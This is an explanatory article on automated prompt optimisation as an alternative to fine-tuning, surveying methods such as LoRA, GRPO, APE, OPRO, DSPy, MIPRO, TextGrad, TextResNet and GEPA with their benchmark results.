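# Automated prompt optimisation as an alternative to fine-tuning, and its limits for multi-step procedures

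## What does it mean to adapt a language model without changing its weights?

Automated prompt optimisation adapts a large language model to a task by searching for better instructions and examples to give it, without changing the model. Fine-tuning, the older method, trains the model further, which changes its weights. A company that wants a general-purpose model to sort customer complaints or answer questions from the company's documents can try either.

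A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The model's weights are the numbers that determine those probabilities. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same from one request to the next. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion weights. A prompt is the text that the model receives with a request. It contains instructions, background material and sometimes demonstrations, which are example inputs paired with their outputs.

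A language model's output depends on both its weights and its prompt, so a developer can improve it by changing either. Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Simplicity is Enough* that methods that change weights need many trial runs and access to the model's gradients, which show how a small change in each weight would affect the result, while prompt methods treat the model as a black box. If a model's owner sells access only to its answers, customers can change only the prompt.

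### How a prompt gets a score

Automating the search requires a metric, a function that scores an output, usually from 0 to 1. For a maths problem, the metric may check only the final number. A rollout is one run of the system on one task, including the scoring, and each rollout takes time and costs money. The target model does the task. An optimiser model, which may be the same model, uses the results to propose new wording, starting from a seed prompt that is often a single line.

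If two hundred prompts are tried on the same fifty questions, the top scorer's lead will be partly due to luck. Researchers therefore divide their tasks into a training set that the optimiser learns from, a validation set for choosing between candidate prompts, and a test set for the final score. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which introduced an optimiser of the same name, used 150 training, 300 validation and 300 test questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions need facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The optimisers had full access to the training questions and answers but received only scores from the validation set.

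Dumitrescu and colleagues used no validation set and picked the prompt with the best training score. They argued that if a business with few labelled examples held some out for validation, it would have less to learn from and the validation set would be unreliable. On public benchmarks, they saw no systematic sign of overfitting, in which prompts suit the training tasks but fail on new ones.

### Three ways of changing the weights

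Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate examples. The developer collects pairs of an input x and a target text y, such as a question in English and the database query that answers it. Training adjusts the weights to make each target token more probable, given the input and the target tokens before it. It does this by maximising the sum of log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) over every position t in every pair. If training updates all the weights, it produces a separate full copy of the model for each task. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives the size of each copy as 350 gigabytes for GPT-3, or about 35 terabytes for a hundred tasks.

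Their remedy, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), trains a small correction to the model's weight matrices instead. LoRA freezes each chosen matrix W₀ and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W₀, so the layer computes W₀x + BAx. A 12,288 by 12,288 matrix in GPT-3 holds about 151 million numbers, while B and A together hold 98,304 at rank 4 (the width of the thin matrices). B starts at zero, so the model begins training unchanged. Hu and colleagues used LoRA to cut the file for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. After training, the developer can add BA into W₀, and the merged model runs as fast as the original. Later variants such as *BaLoRA* (2026) start from the same construction. LoRA is still fine-tuning, even though W₀ is frozen, because the adapted model uses W₀ + BA as its weights.

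Imitation needs target texts. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, needs only a way of scoring answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces it to DeepSeekMath, a project of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. For each task the current model writes a group of answers, and the metric gives each one a reward r. GRPO then computes an advantage for each answer:

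Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose one of four answers is right and scores 1, while the others score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the right answer more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable, with a limit on how far any one update can go. PPO, an older method, needed a second model to estimate the expected score. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), that model is typically as large as the one being trained, and GRPO does without it. If all four answers are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out, the task supplies no gradient. In some versions, a term added to keep the model near its starting point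 still supplies one.

GRPO needs many rollouts. Agrawal and colleagues ran it with LoRA at rank 16 for 500 steps, sampling 12 answers to each of four tasks per step, for a total of 24,000 rollouts. Each rollout contributed a single number to the learning, however long its text was.

### The problem in symbols

Many applications call a model more than once, with searches or other tools in between. Such an application is a compound system, and each model call, with its own prompt, is a module. Agrawal and colleagues write the system as Φ = (M, C, X, Y).

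A simplified version of their question-answering system shows what the symbols mean. A user asks for the 2011 population of the archipelago that includes a certain small parish. The program searches Wikipedia with the question as typed and finds an article on the parish. The module M₁ receives the question and a summary of that article, and writes a second search query. The program runs the second search, and the module M₂ writes an answer from the results of both searches.

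| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| M = ⟨M₁, M₂⟩ | the modules | the query writer and the answer writer |
| C | the control flow | search, call M₁, search again, call M₂ |
| X, Y | the form of the system's input and output | a question; a short answer |
| π₁, π₂ | the modules' prompts | for M₁, at the start: "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." |
| θ₁, θ₂ | the weights behind each module | one open model, Qwen3 8B, serving both |
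| (x, m) | a task: its input x, and the information m needed for scoring | the question; the correct population figure |
| μ | the metric | 1 if the answer matches the figure, otherwise 0 |
| B | the budget of rollouts | 6,871 for GEPA on HotpotQA |

Write Π for all the prompts together and Θ for all the weights. Prompt optimisation looks for

Π⋆ = argmax over Π of E[ μ( Φ(x; Π, Θ), m ) ], using at most B rollouts, with Θ fixed.

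The goal is to find the set of prompts with the highest expected score on tasks of this kind, using at most B rollouts in the search. E is an average over every task the system might be given. Nobody can compute that average, so the average over the validation set serves as an estimate. Agrawal and colleagues state the problem more generally, allowing both Π and Θ to vary, so that they can treat GRPO and prompt optimisers as competing methods for solving the same problem.

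The search is hard for two reasons. Prompts are text, so there is no gradient to follow from a worse prompt to a better one. And a score of 0 for the whole system doesn't show whether M₁ wrote a poor query or M₂ misread a good article. Agrawal and colleagues print an optimised prompt for a query writer of this kind that is many times longer than its seed. It covers the parish case by telling the model to search for the wider region if the question concerns that region and the summary gives the population of a small parish.

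### The first optimisers

The early methods worked on one prompt at a time. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu et al., 2022) introduced Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), which prompts a model to infer an instruction from a handful of example inputs and outputs. It collects about 50 candidate instructions, scores each on training examples and keeps the best. APE's instructions for OpenAI's InstructGPT matched or beat human-written ones on all 24 simple language tasks tested and on 17 of 21 tasks from the BIG-Bench collection. Further rounds of rewording the best candidates improved the results only slightly.

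APE also searched for a better version of "Let's think step by step", a phrase already known to improve a model's arithmetic. The search produced a longer sentence that begins "Let's work this out in a step by step way" and then stresses getting the answer right. The new wording raised InstructGPT's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 40.7 to 43.0 per cent.

APE proposes prompts without considering why earlier ones failed. Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023) addressed this with ProTeGi, described in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*. ProTeGi runs the current prompt on a batch of 64 examples, collects the errors and shows them to a model four at a time, asking what in the prompt could have caused them. In a second request, the model edits the prompt to fix each fault, and in a third it produces paraphrases. The four most promising prompts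 go on to the next of six rounds. Over four classification tasks, including detecting hate speech and sarcasm, ProTeGi improved on the initial prompt by 15.3 per cent on average and on an APE-style search by 3.9 per cent. The smaller margin should be treated with some caution because each task had 150 test examples, and Pryzant and colleagues call the study preliminary.

They named the written criticisms "gradients", by analogy with the quantities that guide ordinary training. The name stuck, though the analogy is doubtful. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) deliberately gave this kind of optimiser wrong answers. A real gradient computed from wrong answers should make a model less accurate, but they found no significant drop in test accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Where the optimiser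 also checked candidates on a validation set, they ran only five trials per setting, so they could have missed a modest drop. They favour the explanation that the criticism mostly teaches the format of the task and general habits, such as reasoning before answering or not settling for "unknown", and seldom anything specific to one question.

OPRO, introduced by Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, searches for better prompts without asking a model to criticise earlier ones. It gives an optimiser model a list of earlier prompts and their scores, in ascending order, along with a few sample problems and a request for a higher-scoring prompt. Each step yields up to eight new prompts, which are added to the list with their scores. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) prints such a list for GSM8K, in which "The answer is" scores 51 and "Let's solve the problem" scores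 72.

OPRO's best-known prompt is "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." With it, Google's PaLM 2-L scored 80.2 per cent on GSM8K, against 34.0 with no instruction and 71.8 with "Let's think step by step". Yang and colleagues also tried APE's winning phrase on PaLM 2-L, and it scored 58.8, well below "Let's think step by step", which it had beaten on InstructGPT. The three prompts ask for the same thing to a human reader, but how well each works depends partly on the model, and the only way to find out is to test it.

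Later optimisers kept these elements and applied them to systems with several prompts. DSPy is a programming framework for building and tuning such systems, TextGrad passes written criticism backwards through them, and GEPA evolves a pool of prompts by analysing failures.

### Readable prompts and soft prompts

Another technique, prompt tuning, also leaves the model's weights unchanged. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) trained soft prompts. A language model first turns each token of its input into a vector, a list of numbers. A soft prompt is a short series of extra vectors at the front of the input, and gradient training sets their values. For the largest version of Google's T5 model, with 11 billion weights, a soft prompt of five vectors contains 20,480 numbers. In the main experiments, which used 100 vectors, soft prompts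 matched full fine-tuning of this model on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks.

A soft prompt takes little storage, but nobody can read it. Lester and colleagues looked up the real words nearest to each trained vector and found sensible clusters, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally", but the words made little sense as an instruction when read in order. Training a soft prompt also requires gradients, so it can't be done on a model behind a closed interface. APE, ProTeGi, OPRO and their successors produce ordinary sentences that a person can check and edit.

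### Knowing that and knowing how

Ordinary sentences can convey both declarative knowledge, which is knowledge of facts, and procedural knowledge, which is knowledge of how to carry out a task. For changing a car tyre, declarative knowledge includes the facts that the spare is under the boot floor and that the wheel nuts loosen anticlockwise. Procedural knowledge covers the order of the steps and their conditions, checks and exceptions: you loosen the nuts before jacking up the car, because afterwards the wheel will spin; on a slope, you block the other wheels first; and you check the nuts again after a short drive. Someone who knows every fact about the car could still get the procedure wrong.

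Optimised prompts contain both declarative and procedural content. Agrawal and colleagues describe GEPA's prompts as "declarative", but they use the word loosely to mean instructions that explain a task instead of giving examples of it. Their query-writing prompt includes a short procedure: read the summary, identify what is missing, then write a query to find it. Dumitrescu and colleagues also report that their optimised prompts contain reusable procedures rather than answers to particular examples.

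A flat prompt is a single block of instructions that the model receives whole on every call. In *Modular Prompt Optimization*, Sharma and Henley (2026) observe that most optimisers of readable prompts revise such a block as a whole, which makes it hard to trace an error to the passage that caused it. A skill is a reusable written procedure for a class of tasks, sometimes with scripts and reference files, that an agent (a model that works in a loop, using tools) can load when needed. Dumitrescu and colleagues' optimiser follows something close to a skill, a written protocol that tells an agent to run the system, study up to 15 of its worst results, revise the prompts and restore the earlier version if the score falls. They reuse this protocol unchanged across tasks.

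## How do DSPy and TextGrad optimise a system made of several prompts?

The early optimisers improved a single prompt, using a score for each version of it. A compound system has several prompts but usually only one score, for the final answer. DSPy tries many combinations of prompts in the whole program and keeps the one that scores best. TextGrad has a model criticise the final output and then, working backwards through the system, suggest how each earlier piece of text should change.

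### Writing a program without writing prompts

Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues (2023) introduced DSPy, an open-source Python framework. The developer declares what each model call takes in and returns, in a declaration called a signature, and the framework writes the prompt. The text "question -> answer" is a complete signature. DSPy turns the field names into instructions, so "english_document -> french_translation" yields a prompt for translating English into French.

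A module combines a signature with a way of prompting. The basic module, Predict, prompts the model for the output directly. ChainOfThought adds a field for the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Each module also holds a list of demonstrations, which starts empty.

A two-hop question-answering program, which searches twice before it answers, needs only a few lines:

```python
class TwoHop(dspy.Module):
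    def __init__(self):
        self.write_query = dspy.ChainOfThought("notes, question -> query")
        self.write_answer = dspy.ChainOfThought("notes, question -> answer")

    def forward(self, question):
        notes = []
        for _ in range(2):
            step = self.write_query(notes=notes, question=question)
            notes += search(step.query)   # returns a list of passages
        return self.write_answer(notes=notes, question=question)
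```

The program has two modules but makes three model calls, because the loop uses the query writer twice. On the first pass the notes are empty, so the query writer has only the question to work from. On the second pass it also receives the passages from the first search. The `forward` function is ordinary Python and determines the control flow.

To optimise the program, the developer supplies a metric and some training questions with their answers, but doesn't have to label good search queries. The metric may only check whether the program's answer matches the correct one, or may also require the answer to appear in a retrieved passage, which penalises answers from the model's memory.

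DSPy then compiles the program using an optimiser, which takes the program, the examples and the metric and returns a copy with the same steps but new text in its prompts. The compiled prompt for the query writer might contain a paragraph of instructions, then four worked examples, each showing notes, a question, some reasoning and a query, and finally the current notes and question. DSPy can save all this as a plain-text file that the developer can read.

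### Demonstrations that the program makes for itself

One of DSPy's simplest optimisers, BootstrapFewShot, leaves the instructions alone and fills the lists of demonstrations. For the two-hop program, it works like this:

1. It runs the program on a training question and records the inputs and outputs of every model call. This record is called a trace.
2. It scores the final answer with the metric.
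3. If the answer passes, each call in the trace becomes a possible demonstration for the module that made it. If the answer fails, the optimiser discards the trace.
4. It repeats this with other questions until it has enough demonstrations, and puts them into the prompts.

By default, DSPy includes up to four of these demonstrations, along with up to 16 plain examples from the training set. The developer can also allow several attempts at each question, with more randomness in the model's output after the first attempt.

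Bootstrapping needs only correct final answers to produce examples of good queries. But because it checks only the final answer, it can also keep bad queries. A model that already knows the answer may give it after a useless search, and that query then becomes an example to imitate. Questions that the program always fails supply no demonstrations, so the examples lean towards easy cases. Khattab and colleagues found that a well-divided program typically succeeds on at least a few training questions. For harder tasks, a stronger model or an already optimised program can act as the teacher that produces the traces.

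Some sets of demonstrations work much better than others, so a variant of the optimiser collects several sets at random and keeps the one with the best validation score. In 2023, Khattab and colleagues used this variant on a two-hop program much like the one above, with GPT-3.5 as the target model. The program answered 39.6 per cent of their HotpotQA test questions correctly, compared with 31.2 per cent when the demonstrations were randomly chosen training examples.

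Khattab and colleagues' results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, show that demonstrations can teach a model something nobody planned. A program that made a single call and was meant to give only an answer scored 24.0 per cent on development questions. Bootstrapping raised this to 44.0 per cent, and a second round, with the optimised program as teacher, raised it to 64.7 per cent. When they read the prompts, they found that the demonstrations let the model use the answer field for reasoning. The metric had accepted those traces because it checked only the final number.

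The traces of successful runs that DSPy uses for prompting can also serve as training data. DSPy's BootstrapFinetune uses them to change a model's weights, and Khattab and colleagues trained a T5 model with 770 million weights in this way.

### Searching 10,000 combinations

The 2023 version of DSPy could choose demonstrations for a program with several prompts, but its optimisers couldn't tune the instructions. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIPRO, which can also tune the instructions. Its successor, MIPROv2, is now part of DSPy.

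MIPROv2 first bootstraps several sets of demonstrations for each module. An optimiser model then writes several candidate instructions for each module. According to the DSPy documentation, this model receives a summary of the training data, a summary of the program's code, some of the bootstrapped demonstrations and a random tip such as "be concise", which adds variety. Finally, MIPROv2 searches for the combination of instructions and demonstrations that works best.

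There are too many combinations of prompts to test. With 10 instructions and 10 sets of demonstrations, one module has 10 × 10 = 100 possible prompts. Two modules have 100 × 100 = 10,000 combinations, and three have a million. Testing all 10,000 two-module combinations on 300 validation questions would take three million rollouts.

MIPROv2 uses Bayesian optimisation. It tests a small number of combinations and uses their scores to build a surrogate, a statistical model that predicts which other combinations are likely to do well. The surrogate in the original MIPRO, a Tree-structured Parzen Estimator, divides the tested combinations into a better group and a worse group, then favours choices that are common in the better group and rare in the worse one.

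Suppose the optimiser has tested 20 combinations and counts the top five as good. Instruction 7 for the query writer appears in three of those five, or 60 per cent, and in one of the other 15, or about 7 per cent. It is nine times as common in the top group, so the next combination will probably include it. Because these frequencies come from few tests, the estimator smooths them, so other instructions still have some chance of being selected. The estimator can also consider choices jointly, which matters if an instruction for the query writer works well only with certain demonstrations for the answer writer.

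Each trial uses only 35 validation tasks by default. After every five trials, MIPROv2 takes the combination with the best average so far and runs it on the full validation set. With 300 validation questions, 50 trials would take 50 × 35 = 1,750 rollouts, and the ten full evaluations would take another 3,000. Even with the runs that collect demonstrations added, this total of 4,750 is a tiny fraction of three million, but the search tests at most half a per cent of the combinations. The scores from single batches are also rough. At an accuracy of around 50 per cent, a score from 35 tasks has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. DSPy's documentation recommends MIPROv2 for developers with 200 or more examples, to prevent overfitting, and simple bootstrapping for those with about ten.

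MIPRO uses the surrogate to handle credit assignment, which means working out how much each module's prompt contributed to the result. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues also tried changing one module at a time, but this was slower and no more effective, partly because an improvement to one module may not show in the final score until another module improves. They also ran OPRO on each module separately, using the whole program's score as the score for every instruction in it. This ignores the credit-assignment problem, but that made little difference for programs this short. OPRO reached 39.0 per cent on HotpotQA, against 36.8 for the version of MIPRO that tunes only instructions. On HoVer, a claim-checking benchmark, OPRO scored 32.5 per cent and the same version of MIPRO scored 33.1.

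Results depended more on what the optimiser changed. The scores below come from Llama 3 8B, a small open model from 2024, so they are now useful mainly for their pattern.

| Task | Unoptimised | Instructions only | Demonstrations only | Both (MIPRO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 36.1 | 36.8 | 45.8 | 46.4 |
| HoVer | 25.3 | 33.1 | 37.2 | 39.0 |
| Heart Disease | 26.8 | 25.8 | 79.2 | 74.2 |
| HotpotQA Conditional | 6.0 | 14.6 | 10.4 | 23.3 |

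Demonstrations produced most of the gain on the first three tasks. The seed prompt for Heart Disease, a diagnosis task, gave no criteria for classifying patients. The instruction optimiser failed to find any, but demonstrations nearly tripled the score.

In HotpotQA Conditional, by contrast, the required format of the answer depends on whether it is a person, a date, a place or something else. A handful of demonstrations can't cover every case, and instructions helped more on this task. But the seed prompt already stated the rules. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues acknowledge that their optimisers had only a limited ability to infer the rules of a complex task without a handwritten seed prompt.

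MIPRO also writes all its instructions before the search begins. The search can show which instructions score well, but it doesn't examine why the program still fails on some questions, and it can't write new instructions in response. TextGrad and GEPA do use failures in this way.

### Passing criticism backwards

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024) modelled *TextGrad* on backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in a neural network. Backpropagation starts from the error in the output and works out how that error depends on the last layer, then uses the result to do the same for each earlier layer in turn. TextGrad works backwards through a compound system in the same way, but uses written criticism instead of numbers.

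It first represents the system as a computation graph. Every piece of text, such as a prompt, a query or an answer, is a variable, and an arrow runs from each variable to whatever the system produces from it. If L is the evaluation of the final output, the "gradient" for a variable v is

∂L/∂v = ⋃ ∇(v, w, ∂L/∂w), taken over every w that the system produces directly from v.

When a model call produced w, ∇ stands for asking a model to read v, w and the criticism of w, then explain how to improve v. The symbol ⋃ means TextGrad collects these explanations, so a variable used in two places receives two of them.

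Take the question from the previous section about the 2011 population of an archipelago, and suppose that the system returns the population of the small parish instead. The first search was fine, but the second query asked about the parish. One backward pass might go as follows:

1. The optimiser model reads the answer and its evaluation. It writes that the answer gives a figure for the parish, while the question concerns the archipelago.
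2. It reads the answer writer's prompt together with the criticism of the answer. It suggests telling the module to check that a figure belongs to the place named in the question.
3. It considers the search results in light of the same criticism, and notes that they cover only the parish and should include an article on the archipelago.
4. It reads the query together with the criticism of the search results, and writes that the query should have named the archipelago.
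5. It reads the query writer's prompt together with the criticism of the query. It suggests telling the module to search for the wider region when the question is about that region.

Each of the five requests corresponds to one arrow in the graph, and TextGrad never makes more than one per arrow. A model then rewrites each of the two prompts, given the current text and the criticism. When TextGrad processes several tasks as a batch, it joins their criticisms before rewriting. It can also show the model earlier versions of the prompt.

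These requests use the same wording for every task, and the variable to improve needn't be a prompt. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also used TextGrad to revise computer code, answers to science questions and descriptions of molecules.

In its prompt experiments, TextGrad used GPT-4o to criticise the work of the weaker GPT-3.5. Each of 12 rounds used three training examples, and a new prompt was kept only if its validation score was higher. On an object-counting task, accuracy rose from 77.8 to 91.9 per cent, compared with 84.9 for DSPy's bootstrapped demonstrations. On GSM8K, both methods raised accuracy from 72.9 to 81.1 per cent, and combining DSPy's demonstrations with TextGrad's instructions gave 82.1. Each of these systems had only one prompt, so the experiments didn't test whether criticism remains useful after passing through several modules.

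### Where the likeness to gradients ends

TextGrad shares the structure of backpropagation. It works backwards, one link at a time, and uses the criticism of later variables to criticise earlier ones. It differs from backpropagation in how it changes the prompt.

Gradient descent updates a weight θ by the rule θ_new = θ − α · ∂L/∂θ, where the step size α determines how far the weight moves. If the loss is smooth and the gradient isn't zero, a small enough step will reduce the loss. Melcer and colleagues point out that the textual version leaves α undefined. A rewrite may alter one word or replace the whole prompt, and even a tiny edit may not improve the prompt. The check on a validation set compensates by rejecting rewrites that score worse.

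Opposing textual gradients also don't cancel out when added, the way equal and opposite numbers do. If one criticism is that answers should be shorter and another is that explanations should be fuller, both remain in the combined text, and the model that rewrites the prompt has to reconcile them.

Melcer and colleagues tested whether passing criticism back in stages helps by comparing it with a single request that produces a new prompt directly from the evaluated answers. They ran each method 30 times without a validation check. The staged method did better on logic puzzles about who is lying, but they found no significant difference on expert science questions or on arithmetic with invented operators. They optimised only one prompt, so the stages may still be useful in systems with more prompts.

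The criticism can also make the prompt worse. *STEVE* (2026) reports that one round of optimisation based on failed cases improved accuracy considerably, while a round based on successful cases reduced it sharply. Its explanation is that a model asked to criticise a correct output has trouble finding a lesson that generalises, so the resulting edit is close to random. But many rounds based only on failed cases also made the prompt worse, which *STEVE* attributes to overfitting.

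*TextualVerifier* (2025) adds a check on the reasoning inside TextGrad by having a model generate several variants of each step and take a majority vote. This raised accuracy from 68.2 to 70.4 per cent and required 5.9 model calls on average.

### Which prompt caused the failure?

In a long chain, one poor criticism can mislead every step that follows from it. In the archipelago example, the optimiser model could have told the answer writer to estimate the population when the search results don't give it. The answer writer had used the search results faithfully. This change would teach it to invent figures and would leave the query writer's fault in place.

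Trace, a framework that Ching-An Cheng and colleagues published in 2024, also records a program's execution as a graph. Its optimiser, OptoPrime, shows a model the relevant part of the graph all at once, rather than passing criticism from one module to the next. The model sees the operations in order, the values they produced and the feedback on the final output, and proposes changes to the adjustable parts in a single reply. It can compare the query with the answer directly, but it has to find the fault in a record that gets longer as the program grows.

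Opsahl-Ong and colleagues tried something similar with a version of OPRO that gave the optimiser model a history of full multi-stage runs and left credit assignment to it. They saw no gain over treating the modules separately, and suspected that information gets lost in long histories. Their optimiser model was usually GPT-3.5, and current models handle long inputs much better, so the result may no longer hold.

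*TextResNet* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the backward pass but adds a decision at every module about whether the fault arose there or upstream. The paper identifies three ways TextGrad's criticism can fail. The criticism can become too vague before it reaches the module that caused the error, make a later module compensate for bad input, or attribute a later module's mistake to an earlier one and so damage a prompt that was working.

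TextResNet first changes the forward run so that each module adds its output to a shared record instead of replacing what came before. The earlier material is then still available when the optimiser looks for the fault. To keep inputs short, each module receives only the fields it needs.

During the backward pass, a model reads each module's prompt, input and output, and writes its criticism under two headings, local and upstream. If the input was sound and the module made the mistake, the criticism goes to that module's prompt and a stop signal keeps it from reaching earlier modules. If the module faithfully used bad input, its prompt stays unchanged and the criticism goes to the module before it. If both were at fault, the model splits the criticism between them.

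A scheduler then decides which prompt to rewrite. It counts the local faults ρₖ that module k has accumulated since its last update, and selects a module with probability

P(k) = exp(ρₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(ρⱼ/τ).

The constant τ controls how strongly the scheduler favours the module with the most faults. With τ = 1, the scheduler would choose a module with five faults over one with two 95 per cent of the time.

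Huang and colleagues illustrate the method with a question about a Chevrolet truck engine, which the system answered with the small-block V8 instead of the Big Block. TextGrad's criticism grew vaguer as it passed back through the system, ending as advice to improve the retrieval of Chevrolet engine types. TextResNet determined that the answer writer had followed its hints faithfully, and passed back a request to search for the Big Block by name. This request identifies the fault precisely, but as an instruction it would help with only one question. The model that rewrites the prompts is therefore instructed to leave out specific names and answers, and to look for a general rule across a batch of failures.

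The comparison covered four systems, mostly built on GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. The HotpotQA score measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with that of the correct answer. BigCodeBench tests programming, PubMedQA contains medical questions, and STaRK-Prime tests how well a system ranks search results.

| Benchmark | Test tasks | Unoptimised | TextGrad | MIPRO, instructions only | TextResNet |
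|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 100 | 33.9 | 24.9 | 44.9 | 46.2 |
| BigCodeBench | 70 | 34.2 | 35.7 | 33.8 | 37.9 |
| PubMedQA | 500 | 57.3 | 57.0 | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| STaRK-Prime | 96 | 39.8 | 41.3 | 41.4 | 41.8 |

On HotpotQA, a five-component chain scored well below its unoptimised version after TextGrad optimised it, and TextResNet beat TextGrad by more than 21 points. This is good evidence that misdirected criticism can make a chain perform much worse and that TextResNet largely prevents this.

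The evidence that TextResNet is better than DSPy's optimiser is weak. It beat MIPRO by 1.3 points on 100 HotpotQA questions and by practically nothing on PubMedQA. Huang and colleagues also ran MIPRO without demonstrations, which produced most of the gain on three of the four tasks in the earlier table. On BigCodeBench, TextResNet's lead over TextGrad is between one and two tasks out of 70.

The TextResNet paper also reports the effect of adding the method's parts to TextGrad one at a time. On HotpotQA, the shared record raised the score from 24.9 to 32.2. Splitting the criticism into local and upstream faults raised it to 36.7, and stopping or redirecting the criticism accordingly raised it to 37.7. The scheduler brought the largest gain, raising the score to 46.2. Since the scheduler relies on the counts of local faults, part of that gain is due to the split.

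Huang and colleagues tested the diagnosis more directly by planting a fault. They shuffled the output of the first HotpotQA module between tasks, so that the second module received sensible text about the wrong question. At the last module in the chain, TextResNet correctly attributed the fault to the input in 96 per cent of cases. Four annotators also labelled criticism from 50 optimisation runs, and judged about 25 per cent of TextGrad's to be specific and addressed to the right module, compared with about 85 per cent of TextResNet's.

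TextResNet's advantage over TextGrad depends on how much the modules rely on one another. It was only 0.4 points in the STaRK-Prime system, where two modules score the search results independently before a final step combines the scores.

Some faults come from how modules work together. If two agents find conflicting evidence and neither prompt explains how to resolve the conflict, both need to follow the same rule. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) designed *CEPO* for such cases. It places a shared prompt about coordination before each agent's own prompt. An existing optimiser, such as OPRO or ProTeGi, first improves the shared prompt while the others stay fixed, then improves the individual prompts.

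Kim and colleagues tested this on a system of five agents that answers questions about long documents. Its accuracy was 54.1 per cent at the start and 57.9 after ordinary prompt optimisation. Separating the shared prompt from the individual ones raised it to 58.6. When the optimiser also received different guidance for the two kinds of prompt, accuracy reached 61.0.

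## How does GEPA improve prompts by reflecting on failures?

GEPA keeps a pool of versions of a system and revises several of them, including some with low average scores, whereas TextGrad improves one version at a time. GEPA is short for Genetic-Pareto. New prompts descend from older ones, as in a genetic algorithm, and a rule named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto determines which prompts get revised. In a step that Agrawal and colleagues call reflection, a model reads a record of what the system did, along with the evaluator's written comments, and then revises the prompt.

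### One round of the search

A candidate is a full set of prompts for the system, one for each module. GEPA starts with a single candidate, made up of the seed prompts, and scores it on every validation task. It then repeats these steps:

1. Choose a candidate from the pool as the parent.
2. Choose one of its modules. The modules take turns.
3. Run the parent on a batch of three training tasks and record what the module read and wrote.
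4. Score the results and collect the evaluator's written feedback.
5. Show the optimiser model the module's current prompt, the records, the scores and the feedback, and ask it for a better prompt.
6. Copy the parent, put the new prompt in place of the old one, and run the copy on the same three tasks.
7. If the copy scores higher than the parent did, add it to the pool and score it on the whole validation set. Otherwise discard it.

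When the budget of rollouts runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average validation score.

The test in step 7 takes few rollouts but is unreliable. A rewrite that is no better than its parent will still beat it on a batch of three tasks about 34 per cent of the time, if each has an even chance of solving any task. The full validation that follows is much more reliable but takes many more rollouts. On HotpotQA, a rejected rewrite uses six rollouts and an accepted one uses 306, so the budget of 6,871 rollouts allows at most 21 additions to the pool.

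Agrawal and colleagues report that validation used most of GEPA's rollouts. GEPA needed between 79 and 737 rollouts on training tasks to reach its best prompts. To use fewer rollouts, *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) proposes letting accepted rewrites become parents immediately and delaying full validation until the pool is complete.

The request in step 5, worded the same way for every task, is for the optimiser model to work out what the task is, write down "all niche and domain specific factual information" about it, and include any general strategy that worked. The resulting prompts can be very specific. The GEPA project page shows a prompt for AIME, an American mathematics competition, that contains notes on several types of problem and gives the final value for one problem, 41/800.

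It isn't clear that collecting facts in this way helps in general. *What Should the Reflector See?* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) compares nine versions of the reflection step on five datasets, using a search modelled on GEPA with the small open model Qwen3.5-9B as both target and optimiser. Asking for domain facts, rather than forbidding them, raised accuracy by 6.2 points on HotpotQA but lowered it by 2.2 points on olympiad mathematics. The average difference was 0.9 points.

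### What written feedback adds to a score

Evaluators often produce useful text and then discard it. A program that tests code may receive a compiler error naming the faulty line, then report only a score of 0. GEPA replaces the metric with a feedback function that returns both the score and this text.

On IFBench, a benchmark of requests with precise constraints on the answer, a score can leave out much of the information about which constraints failed. If a request has five constraints, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns of success and failure. An all-or-nothing score sorts them into two groups, and the fraction of constraints met sorts them into six. GEPA's feedback function for IFBench lists the constraints that the answer met and those it broke, so the optimiser model receives the exact pattern.

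Feedback can also address a single module. On HotpotQA, after each search, the feedback function lists the relevant articles that the system still hasn't found. In the earlier archipelago example, the feedback for the query writer would show that the article on the archipelago was still missing. The optimiser model can then check the query and find that it was about the parish.

*Object Aligner* (Drchal, 2026) measured the value of such text by running GEPA with and without it while keeping the scores the same. The paper's scoring program, also called Object Aligner, compares structured output with the correct answer and lists the corrections that would raise the score most. The figures below are averages over ten runs with the open model Gemma-4-26B, on a scale from 0 to 1.

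| Task | Score only | Score and corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting entities and relations from scientific text (SciERC) | 0.283 | 0.451 |
| Building an organisation chart that uses arbitrary codes | 0.622 | 0.963 |
| Putting the sentences of a story in order (ROCStories) | 0.867 | 0.868 |

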